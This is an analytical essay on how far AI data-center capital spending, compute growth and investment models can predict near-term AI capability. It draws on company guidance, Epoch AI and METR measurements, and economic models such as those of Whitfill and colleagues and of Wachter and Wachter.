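# What capital flows can and cannot tell forecasters about near-term AI capability

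## What counts as capital and what counts as capability

Capital flows into artificial intelligence (AI) are the sums that companies, lenders and investors put into building and running AI systems, including equipment spending, venture funding, debt and share purchases. Much of the money ends up in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips that developers use to train AI models and run them for customers. Five American companies build most of these data centers: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The industry calls them hyperscalers because each owns very large cloud data centers, whose computing power it uses or rents out.

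In 2025 the five spent about $380 billion on long-lived assets, and in 2026 they are on course to spend about twice as much. Forecasters have reason to consider this spending when predicting near-term AI capability (up to about three years ahead), because AI runs on chips and buildings, and people who risk hundreds of billions of dollars have presumably studied its prospects. Whether the spending is a good guide depends on which spending forecasters consider and what they use it to predict.

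### Kinds of capital flow

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Capex already spent is the firmest number in the field, because it appears in accounts the company files with the US securities regulator, and the company can recover the money only by using or selling what it bought. But companies record capex before all the equipment it pays for is working. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter's guide to the companies' filings, reports that $145 billion of Alphabet's assets were still in construction or assembly at the end of September 2026.

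Guidance is a company's public, non-binding forecast of its capex, which it usually updates with its quarterly results. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the 2026 guidance of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta and gets at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. The small net drop in October came from Microsoft, which cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief said at the same time that demand still exceeded supply. A cut in guidance can therefore result from a construction delay rather than a decision to invest less. For 2027, the companies have so far given only phrases such as "increase significantly" and "meaningfully more".

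Multi-year commitments are further out. These are contracts to buy servers, electricity or buildings later. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes an October 2026 Bloomberg tally of more than $3 trillion in commitments by the five hyperscalers, made up of $1.3 trillion in leases that have not started and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Some of the leases run for 30 years, and some of the orders are unrelated to data centers.

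Sean shows that the companies also count purchase commitments differently. Alphabet includes open purchase orders in its $924 billion total and counts multi-year contracts with variable prices or volumes at their contractual maximum. Meta's $455 billion covers only contracts it cannot cancel, with variable ones counted at their minimum. Amazon leaves out routine orders, which it can generally cancel, and Microsoft publishes no total. Part of Alphabet's lead over Meta therefore comes from different accounting rules. For a near-term forecast, the due dates matter more than the totals. Of Alphabet's commitments, $213 billion fall due within twelve months, while $167 billion of Meta's fall due by the end of 2027.

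Even the length of a commitment can be hard to determine. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026) relays in Chinese a Wall Street Journal analysis of Hyperion, a giant data center that Meta is building in Louisiana. Funds under the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own most of it, and the joint venture raised about $27 billion by selling bonds. Meta will rent the site from 2029 for an initial four years, with options to extend to twenty. If it leaves early, it must compensate the bondholders for their losses. Meta discloses a lease commitment of $12.3 billion, which covers only the first term, but its guarantee to the bondholders ties it to the site for much longer.

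Debt of this sort matters more than it did, because spending has outrun the companies' own cash. Fitzgerald puts the four largest spenders' combined free cash flow (what remains after running costs and capex) at $62 billion for the year to September 2026, down 70 percent from a year earlier. Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants* reports that the newspaper Nikkei counted about $1.35 trillion of reported debt at five large US technology companies and a further $1.65 trillion of liabilities outside their balance sheets. Debt is firm once the borrower has the cash. But it is weak evidence about the technology, because a lender earns the same interest whether AI turns out to be merely useful or world-changing, and mainly needs the borrower to stay solvent.

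In a venture round, a private company sells new shares to a group of investors at an agreed price. The money is firm once paid, but the announced total may include later instalments that depend on conditions. The company's headline valuation is even less firm, because it is the price a few buyers agreed to multiplied by all the shares in existence. Buying shares on a stock exchange commits the buyer least, because the buyer can sell them the next day. Unless the company is issuing new shares, the payment goes to the previous owner and adds nothing to what the company can spend.

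These flows overlap, so adding them counts some dollars several times. A venture fund may invest in an AI developer, which pays a cloud company, which buys chips. The same dollar then appears as venture funding, cloud revenue and capex.

### The present scale

The table gives capex in billions of dollars. The figures for 2022 to 2025 and for 2027 come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a June 2026 economics working paper by Wachter and Wachter. The 2026 figures, except Oracle's, are the companies' own guidance as of October, compiled by Fitzgerald.

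| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 56 (spent) | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 776–796 | 1,090 |

Oracle's financial year ends in May, so its 2026 figure is an actual result. 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's investor day, puts it at $55.7 billion, below the $65 billion Wachter and Wachter had expected. The report gives $90–95 billion for the year to May 2027, also below their estimate for that year. Counting that later year as Oracle's 2026 would raise the total to $810–835 billion. Microsoft's figures up to 2025 are for years ending in June, but its 2026 guidance is for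 the calendar year.

No company has issued formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter's $1,090 billion is an informed estimate, built company by company from signed leases, supply contracts, revenue targets and similar disclosures. Their figures include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leave out the developer xAI and four smaller cloud companies, which together added about $38 billion in 2025. Their earlier, lower figure of $755 billion for the five firms' 2026 capex equals about 2.4 percent of US output, well above the peak of the 1990s telecommunications boom.

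Other published totals cover different sets of firms. Fitzgerald thinks capex for four companies, excluding Oracle, will likely reach a trillion dollars in 2027. According to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026), the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings adds SpaceX to the five and expects capex to pass $1.3 trillion by 2027, with spending above operating cash in both 2026 and 2027. TrendForce, a market research firm, counts nine companies, four of them Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives TrendForce's totals as $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027.

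Mixing these series produces growth rates that nobody forecast. Within any one series, spending is expected to rise by roughly 35 to 60 percent, but comparing TrendForce's 2027 total with the four-company guidance for 2026 makes it appear to double in a year.

### What capability means

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone earns money from it. Testers usually compare models with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark becomes less useful as scores approach the maximum, because it no longer separates good models from better ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organization RAND, gives scores for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44 percent in 2020, and several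 models passed 86 percent by 2024, close to the expert level of about 90 percent. Scores can also rise because the questions have leaked into the training data.

The time horizon avoids the ceiling by measuring in hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A five-hour horizon means the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model may need far less time. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and in December 2025 METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer,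 harder set of tasks.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably affects the economy. The gaps between these stages can be long. Productivity gains from electric power in American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption. Deployment can be fast, though, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. So a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

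Revenue and profit are even further removed from capability, and they need not move together. Meta has told investors that its AI system Muse takes a lot of computing power to run, and that it expects cost efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year, which would make profit possible once revenue has grown. Share prices can also fall when AI works fairly well. Alphabet's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but its total revenue and earnings fell short of analysts' expectations and its shares lost almost 13 percent in a day. Chittum reports that investors worried about slowing growth in Google's search business and feared that AI was taking business from it.

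### Money as a cause and money as evidence

Money matters to forecasts of AI capability in two ways. It helps cause capability by buying compute, the amount of calculation available for building and running AI systems, which allows larger training runs and more experiments. The buyer's beliefs don't change this effect, so a data center built out of vanity performs the same calculations as one built on careful analysis. Money is also evidence of what its owners think. Economists infer people's beliefs or wants from what they pay for, and call this revealed preference. When one investor buys existing shares from another, the sale adds no compute, but the price still reflects their expectations.

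The standard measure of the strength of such evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For example, someone in a windowless office sees a colleague arrive with an umbrella, and knows that this colleague carries one on 60 percent of rainy days and 20 percent of dry days. The likelihood ratio for rain is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying the earlier odds of rain by this ratio gives the updated odds, so odds of 1 to 4 (a 20 percent chance) become 3 to 4 (about 43 percent). If the colleague carried an umbrella every day, the ratio would be 1, and seeing the umbrella would give no information about the weather.

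A trillion dollars of capex is strong evidence of coming capability only if companies would have been much less likely to spend it had progress been about to stall.

Sarma and colleagues treat the spending as an implicit forecast of artificial general intelligence, by which they mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They argue that this "market weight signal" is strong because the firms have "skin in the game", since they lose money if they are wrong, while pundits and survey respondents do not. They contrast the present with the AI boom of the 1980s, whose most ambitious single project, the knowledge base Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade. Large technology firms now spend hundreds of times that amount each year. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because it sets one project against an industry, but a fairer one would not close a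 gap that large. Having money at stake makes it unlikely that the firms privately expect AI to disappoint, but they may still have misjudged the technology.

The main weakness Sarma and colleagues identify is circularity. The firms that invest most are often also the ones that predict the fastest progress, so a chief executive's forecast and the same company's capex largely reflect one opinion. A forecaster who treats them as separate evidence counts that opinion twice. Sarma and colleagues add that fear of a rival, or a shortage of equally attractive uses for the cash, could produce much the same spending.

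Their premise that the firms invest on "expectations of transformative capabilities" has a further difficulty. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, when they present their results. For the third quarter of 2026, the count was zero at both Amazon and Alphabet. Amazon justified its capex by saying that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Executives talk to shareholders in terms of sales, so their silence does not prove that they doubt superintelligence is coming. But a plan like Amazon's may only require customers to buy much more of what AI can already do.

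## How money becomes computing power and then capability

Hyperscalers' spending raises AI capability only after it has paid for working chips and a developer has used them to build a better model. A cloud company orders chips, usually in complete servers or racks. A chip factory makes them, and a server company such as Dell assembles the machines. Meanwhile, contractors put up the building, and someone has to secure electricity for it. Once the machines run, the cloud company uses them itself or rents them to a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer divides them between serving customers and R&D compute, which covers research experiments and training runs. Customers see a new model only after a training run and further testing.

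### Waiting for the machines

Dell's order book gives an idea of how long the queue for AI servers is. According to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), Dell's revenue from AI servers was $16.4 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, and it took $60.9 billion of new orders. It still had $95 billion of orders to fill, which would take almost six quarters at that rate of delivery.

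Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated in 2025 how lead times grow with the size of an investment. Lead time is the period between planning a new model and deploying it. Developers run into new obstacles as they spend more.

| Main obstacle | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | close to none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
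| Building a data center | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. This slows growth partly because construction takes longer and partly because investors are cautious. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors expand in smaller steps and look at the returns from each before deciding on the next. The longer a step takes, the later they decide. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which then had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay it until about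 2035.

Epoch AI acknowledges several weak points in this forecast. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, while similar projects usually take one to two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the funding, or open a large site building by building. Epoch AI accepts that a tenfold increase might add only four months. However, it expects Meta's Hyperion to take four to five years from start to finish.

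Growth in developers' compute spending has sped up so far. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year, up from 2.2-fold in 2025. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop it. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These figures are evidence against an early slowdown, but not much evidence about a later one, because projects that take three years or more have hardly had time to delay anyone.

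The delay between payment and capability makes near-term forecasting easier in one respect. Much of the compute that developers will use in 2027 is already on order or under construction, so forecasters can estimate it without guessing what investors will decide next year. Alphabet, for example, has $145 billion of unfinished assets on its books. A new commitment to a giant site mostly affects capability at the very end of a three-year forecast or later.

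### What the money buys

Spending can rise without a matching rise in compute when equipment prices go up. In October 2026, TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 capex growth at nine large cloud companies from 50 to 60 percent. *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 金融界, gives TrendForce's reasons: higher expected prices for complete servers, shortages that raise quotations for parts, and suppliers' demands for advance payment. None of these by itself increases the number of machines bought, and advance payment only moves cash from a later year to an earlier one.

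If a company spends 60 percent more and prices rise by 20 percent, it gets 33 percent more equipment (1.60/1.20 = 1.33). It would have got more by spending 50 percent more at unchanged prices. A price rise of only 7 percent is enough for the spending in TrendForce's new forecast to buy fewer machines than the spending in its old one would have bought at unchanged prices, since 1.60/1.50 is about 1.07. A forecaster who took the revision to mean more compute might therefore have got even the direction of the change wrong.

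TrendForce's figures for AI servers imply a much larger price rise. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce expects revenue from these servers to grow from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while shipments rise by almost 36 percent. Revenue per server would then rise by about 41 percent. Some of that increase pays for scarce memory and other parts, and some pays for better machines, because buyers are moving to rack-sized systems with newer chips. A count of servers misses that improvement. Price increases also vary by supplier. Dell's AI server revenue, for example, doubled over a year mainly because it sold more units.

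Better chips work in the buyer's favor. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom, and *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) tracks their shipments. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of chips shipped rose by about 65 percent over the previous quarter, to roughly 800,000, but their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. The average TPU shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter.

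*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* adds up the computing power of all AI chips sold across the industry each quarter. This new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. The slowdown may only reflect a pause between chip generations, as Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

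Total capacity counts every chip sold to date instead of one quarter's sales. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it rose 2.6-fold in a year when measured in raw calculations. An older Epoch AI estimate, from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, was 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022. Li's 4.6-fold figure is for agentic inference, which means running AI systems that work through a task in many steps. It is higher because newer chips improve that kind of work by more than their raw speed suggests. The 4.6-fold figure is therefore better for forecasting how many AI agents companies can run, while a figure closer to 2.6-fold is better for forecasting training runs.

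Comparing spending with new capacity gives a rough measure of the combined effect of prices and better chips. The five hyperscalers' capex rose by 69 percent in 2025, while new capacity grew about 2.5-fold, so each dollar bought nearly 50 percent more computing power than the year before. In 2026, the capex of TrendForce's nine companies is on course to rise by 106 percent. If new capacity again grows 2.5-fold, the gain per dollar will shrink to about 20 percent. Both estimates of the gain per dollar could be well off, because the spending and chip sales cover different buyers and capex includes buildings and warehouses. If spending rises by 60 percent in 2027, as forecast, and each dollar buys 20 to 50 percent more computing power, new capacity would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.4, slightly more slowly than now.

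### Who gets the compute

Most of this capacity belongs to companies that sell it or use it for many other things. The five hyperscalers held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the total that year. Google and Meta also develop leading models, so the share used for frontier AI as a whole was larger. Because the three developers' share is small, their compute can grow faster than the industry's for a while. If they doubled their share while total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, their compute would grow more than fivefold. They could not double their share many times before they were using all the available capacity.

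AI developers use the same chips to serve customers and to run experiments. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A developer short of chips must choose between turning customers away and running fewer experiments. Revenue from customers pays for future chips, so a developer might accept slower research this year to afford more research later. Outsiders can rarely see how a company makes this choice. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

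The R&D part goes into experiments and training runs. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations. A thousand H100s running for two months perform roughly 10^24 operations at realistic efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy 200,000 H100s for a little over three months. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than total computing capacity is growing now. Developers can sustain that growth only by taking a larger share of the world's chips or giving a larger share of their own to training.

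### From compute to time horizon

How much capability does more R&D compute produce? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a small mathematical model to answer this. It starts with two equations. The first concerns a single AI model:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon and C is the compute used for training. A measures the quality of the algorithms as a multiplier. If new methods get the same result from half the training compute, A has doubled. The product A × C is called effective compute, and F is a function that turns it into a time horizon. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

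dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the improvement per unit of time, ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Economists have long used equations of this form for technical progress in general, usually with researchers as the input. Whitfill and colleagues use experimental compute alone because they assume that a shortage of compute slows AI research more than a shortage of people does.

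The next step is to work with growth rates, written g. Dividing the second equation by A shows that g(A), the growth rate of algorithms, is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, which requires λ × g(E) = β × g(A). In the long run, then:

g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

Algorithms improve at a steady rate only as long as experimental compute keeps growing. From the first equation, the time horizon grows at the combined rate of training compute and algorithms, multiplied by a number ε:

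g(Y) = ε × [g(C) + g(A)]

The number ε is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by one percent and algorithms stay the same. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total R&D compute, written R, all of them grow at the same rate and the result is simple:

g(Y) = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, doubling training compute alone lengthens the time horizon by 37 percent. Doubling all R&D compute lengthens it by about 85 percent once algorithmic progress has fully responded to the increase. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

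That last claim depends on ε staying constant as AI improves. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from history, since R&D compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which their equations allow only if ε was constant. But many other things grew steadily in those years, including AI companies' staff, so the two trends fit the theory without showing that one caused the other.

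They therefore tested directly whether ε is constant. If it is, models that share the same algorithms and differ only in training compute should fall on a straight line when compute and time horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. They used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each in several sizes. For Llama they measured time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and for the rest they inferred them from scores on other benchmarks. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 90.6 percent of the variation in time horizon within each group. The fit flattened somewhat for the largest models. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which uses compute inefficiently in the small versions. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 94.9 percent.

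Whitfill and colleagues call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive. A downward-bending curve, in which each further increase in compute helps less, fits slightly better, at 97.2 percent. The test also compares only models with the same algorithms, so it cannot show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic improvement, which supplies about half of the growth in their equations.

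The forecast uses OpenAI's own plans for compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumes that calculation per dollar will keep improving at its past rate. Under these plans, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI then reaches one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend simply continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Longer horizons and higher reliability are delayed more because AI reaches them after more time in the slow phase. With the downward-bending curve, even the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers as a second input changes little, since halving compute growth still reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent, instead of 50.

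### What happened in 2026

A year later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported the doubling time of 3.6 months and the horizons of up to 27 hours. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the old seven-month doubling time. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, so going from 27 hours to a month takes 2.6 doublings. If the pace holds, public models will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in about ten months, around September 2027. The slowdown in OpenAI's plans would then come after this milestone and affect only longer tasks.

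Meanwhile, annual growth in new chip capacity fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold, a drop of about half on the logarithmic scale the equations use. Given those figures, a forecaster using the model of Whitfill and colleagues would have expected the growth of time horizons to halve too, but it nearly doubled.

Industry-wide chip sales are a poor proxy for one developer's R&D compute, and the developer's own spending is a better one. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. If each dollar also buys 20 to 50 percent more calculation than the year before, its compute grows five- to sixfold, and the equations give a doubling time of five to six months. OpenAI's slower growth gives six to seven months. Compute can therefore account for perhaps a fifth to a third of the acceleration at Anthropic. A doubling time of 3.6 months from compute alone would require R&D compute to grow ten- to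 fourteenfold a year, far more than either company's spending suggests. However, these spending totals include the cost of serving customers, and R&D compute may have grown faster or slower than the total.

Measurements of capability are also less certain than a figure like 3.6 months suggests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR needed them because, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old set. Changing the tasks can alter the apparent trend. After an earlier change in January 2026, METR (2026) could not directly compare growth rates over the whole period because it had not retested the oldest models. The results also depend on choices in the analysis.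 When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent and those of older models by less.

Estimates for single models are even more uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from that December 2025 result, as in the old trend, it would reach about 14 hours in November 2026. The measured 27 hours is less than twice that, and errors of a factor of two in either direction are normal for METR's estimates, so this measurement alone would not rule out the old trend. The slope across many models is stronger evidence of acceleration because it depends less on any one model.

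The 27-hour time horizon applies to tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. METR's earlier work found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. A month-long horizon in 2027 would cover a month of well-specified software work that doesn't require consulting colleagues.

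### Other sources of progress

The equations include better algorithms only as a product of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. That range is too wide to show how much of past progress came from algorithms and how much from hardware. Some improvements also cost little. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with an amount of compute that Epoch AI thinks a company could rent for tens of millions of dollars. Such improvements hardly show up in capex, so a forecaster who watches only capital flows learns of them after the fact.

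A new training method can change the relation between compute and capability. Since 2024 developers have expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and much of METR's task set is of this type. Whitfill and colleagues took their value of ε from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which predate most of this expansion, so it may be too low for newer models. The gain may also be partly temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. Once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as total compute.

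The largest omission from Whitfill and colleagues' forecast is AI that does research. They assume there will be no what they call "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its successors faster and faster without needing more hardware, and they say their forecast holds only until such a process begins. There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up research. METR gained unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent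 further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

A doubled pace closely matches the drop in METR's doubling time from 7 to 3.6 months. The result surprised Lifland and colleagues so much that all of them now expect an AI in 2027 that a developer would prefer to its entire human research staff, unless companies deliberately slow down.

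Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent. Researchers who work faster with AI have more ideas to test, and testing them takes compute, so their company has good reason to buy more. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes the work of both people and AI. If research labor doubles and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46. If both double, the rate of progress doubles, and 45 percent of the speedup is due to compute. Some of the added labor comes from new employees, which lowers AI's share further, and Tadepalli estimates that share at less than half.

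For anyone who forecasts from capital flows, this disagreement matters more than the exact doubling time. If Tadepalli is right, money still stands behind much of the acceleration, and a developer that could not buy more chips would soon slow down. If METR's guess is nearer the truth, capability can accelerate even while purchases of chips grow more slowly, and capex tells forecasters less each year. The redactions make it hard to choose. I would put more weight on Tadepalli's correction than on either exact share, because

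 Anthropic's compute spending did grow about fourfold a year over the period, while the exponents in the formula are uncertain.

### When compute stops growing

The same equations suggest what would happen if investment fell sharply. Chips already installed would keep running, so compute would at first stop growing rather than shrink. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would still make discoveries, though at a declining rate, so the long-run version of the model, in which the time horizon stops growing when compute does, is misleading over a few years. Given the estimated 3.5-fold yearly improvement in algorithms, the time horizon would at first keep growing at about half its 2019–2025 rate, doubling every 14 or 15 months instead of every seven.

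The decline after that depends on λ. If λ is 0.5, for example, and experimental compute had been growing fourfold a year before the stop, algorithmic progress takes about a year and a half to slow to half its former rate. Considerable progress could therefore still occur within a three-year forecast after an investment crash, even without counting research done by AI.

An actual cut in R&D compute, through bankruptcy or regulation for instance, would have a larger effect. Under Tadepalli's formula, a developer that lost nine tenths of its R&D compute but kept all its research labor would make software progress at about 35 percent of the earlier rate. But AI systems that do research run on the same chips, so the cut would also reduce research labor. If labor fell by nine tenths too, progress would drop to a tenth of the earlier rate. Human researchers would remain, so software progress should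 slow by a factor of three to ten, and the more of the research AI already does, the closer the factor would be to ten. New training runs would also shrink. The developer would still have its trained models and could keep improving them on its remaining chips.

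## What data-center spending implies its buyers expect

A company that buys a data center normally expects to earn back more than it paid. Economists can therefore use revealed preference to estimate what the hyperscalers expect AI to earn, by asking what earnings would make purchases of this size worthwhile. Inferring what AI will be able to do from those expected earnings takes further steps, which are the weaker part of the argument.

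### What the argument assumes

Inferring buyers' expectations from their spending requires assuming that firms try to maximize their value. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026), the economist Jessica Wachter calls this an "a priori assumption" of her work. She defends it by saying she thinks the largest American companies have mostly allocated their capital well over the past twenty years. Her interviewer, Teddy Downey, countered that these companies had stayed big by buying their competitors, and that almost everything Meta tried apart from buying Instagram and WhatsApp had failed. Unprofitable investments don't violate the assumption if managers were aiming for profit, but it fails if they spent for another reason, such as fear of a rival.

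Firms must also know their prospects. Hyperscalers can see their order books and how much their customers use AI, which outsiders mostly can't. But nobody has private data on what models will do in 2029. A Federal Reserve research note (2026) revisits a 2007 model of the boom and bust in information technology, in which even careful firms sometimes build too much because they don't know the size of a technological advance. The note cites as precedents the nineteenth-century canal and railroad expansions, which both ended with substantial overcapacity.

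Finally, the spending must be costly to reverse, or it would be evidence of little more than a passing mood. Capex meets this condition better than share purchases do, because a hyperscaler that loses faith in AI has to sell used chips when other companies may be doing the same. Chips also lose value quickly, so buying them implies only short-term expectations. If a chip lasts four years, its buyer needs to expect about four years of revenue and can have no opinion about 2035. Buildings and power connections last much longer, but they make up only about a third of the cost of an AI data center. Most of the spending therefore reflects expectations about the next few years, which makes it useful for near-term forecasts.

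### From spending to productivity

Wachter and Wachter turn this reasoning into a model with two sectors, AI and the rest of the economy. Output in each sector follows the same formula:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

Y is the sector's yearly output and K is its capital (equipment and buildings). Productivity, z, covers everything that lets the same capital produce more. The exponent α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and Wachter and Wachter give it the common value of one third. If z stays the same, each additional dollar of capital adds less output than the one before.

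How much capital will a firm want? Holding a dollar of AI equipment for a year costs 25 cents in lost value, and Wachter and Wachter assume that its owners require a return of another 15 cents. The sum, 40 cents, is the user cost of capital. A firm gains by buying more equipment while another dollar of it adds more than 40 cents of output a year, and should stop when the two are equal:

α × (z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

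The left side is the marginal product of capital, the extra yearly output from one more dollar of it. On the right, r is the required return and δ the rate of depreciation. Solving for K gives:

K = z × [α / (r + δ)]^(1/(1−α))

The capital a firm wants is therefore proportional to its productivity. In a comparison of the same firm before and after a productivity boom, the term in square brackets cancels:

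K(after) / K(before) = z(after) / z(before)

This capital ratio lets Wachter and Wachter infer a change in productivity from investment without knowing what return the firms require. Their full version has another factor for the chance of a further boom, but they set that chance close to zero for the years up to 2027, so the factor drops out.

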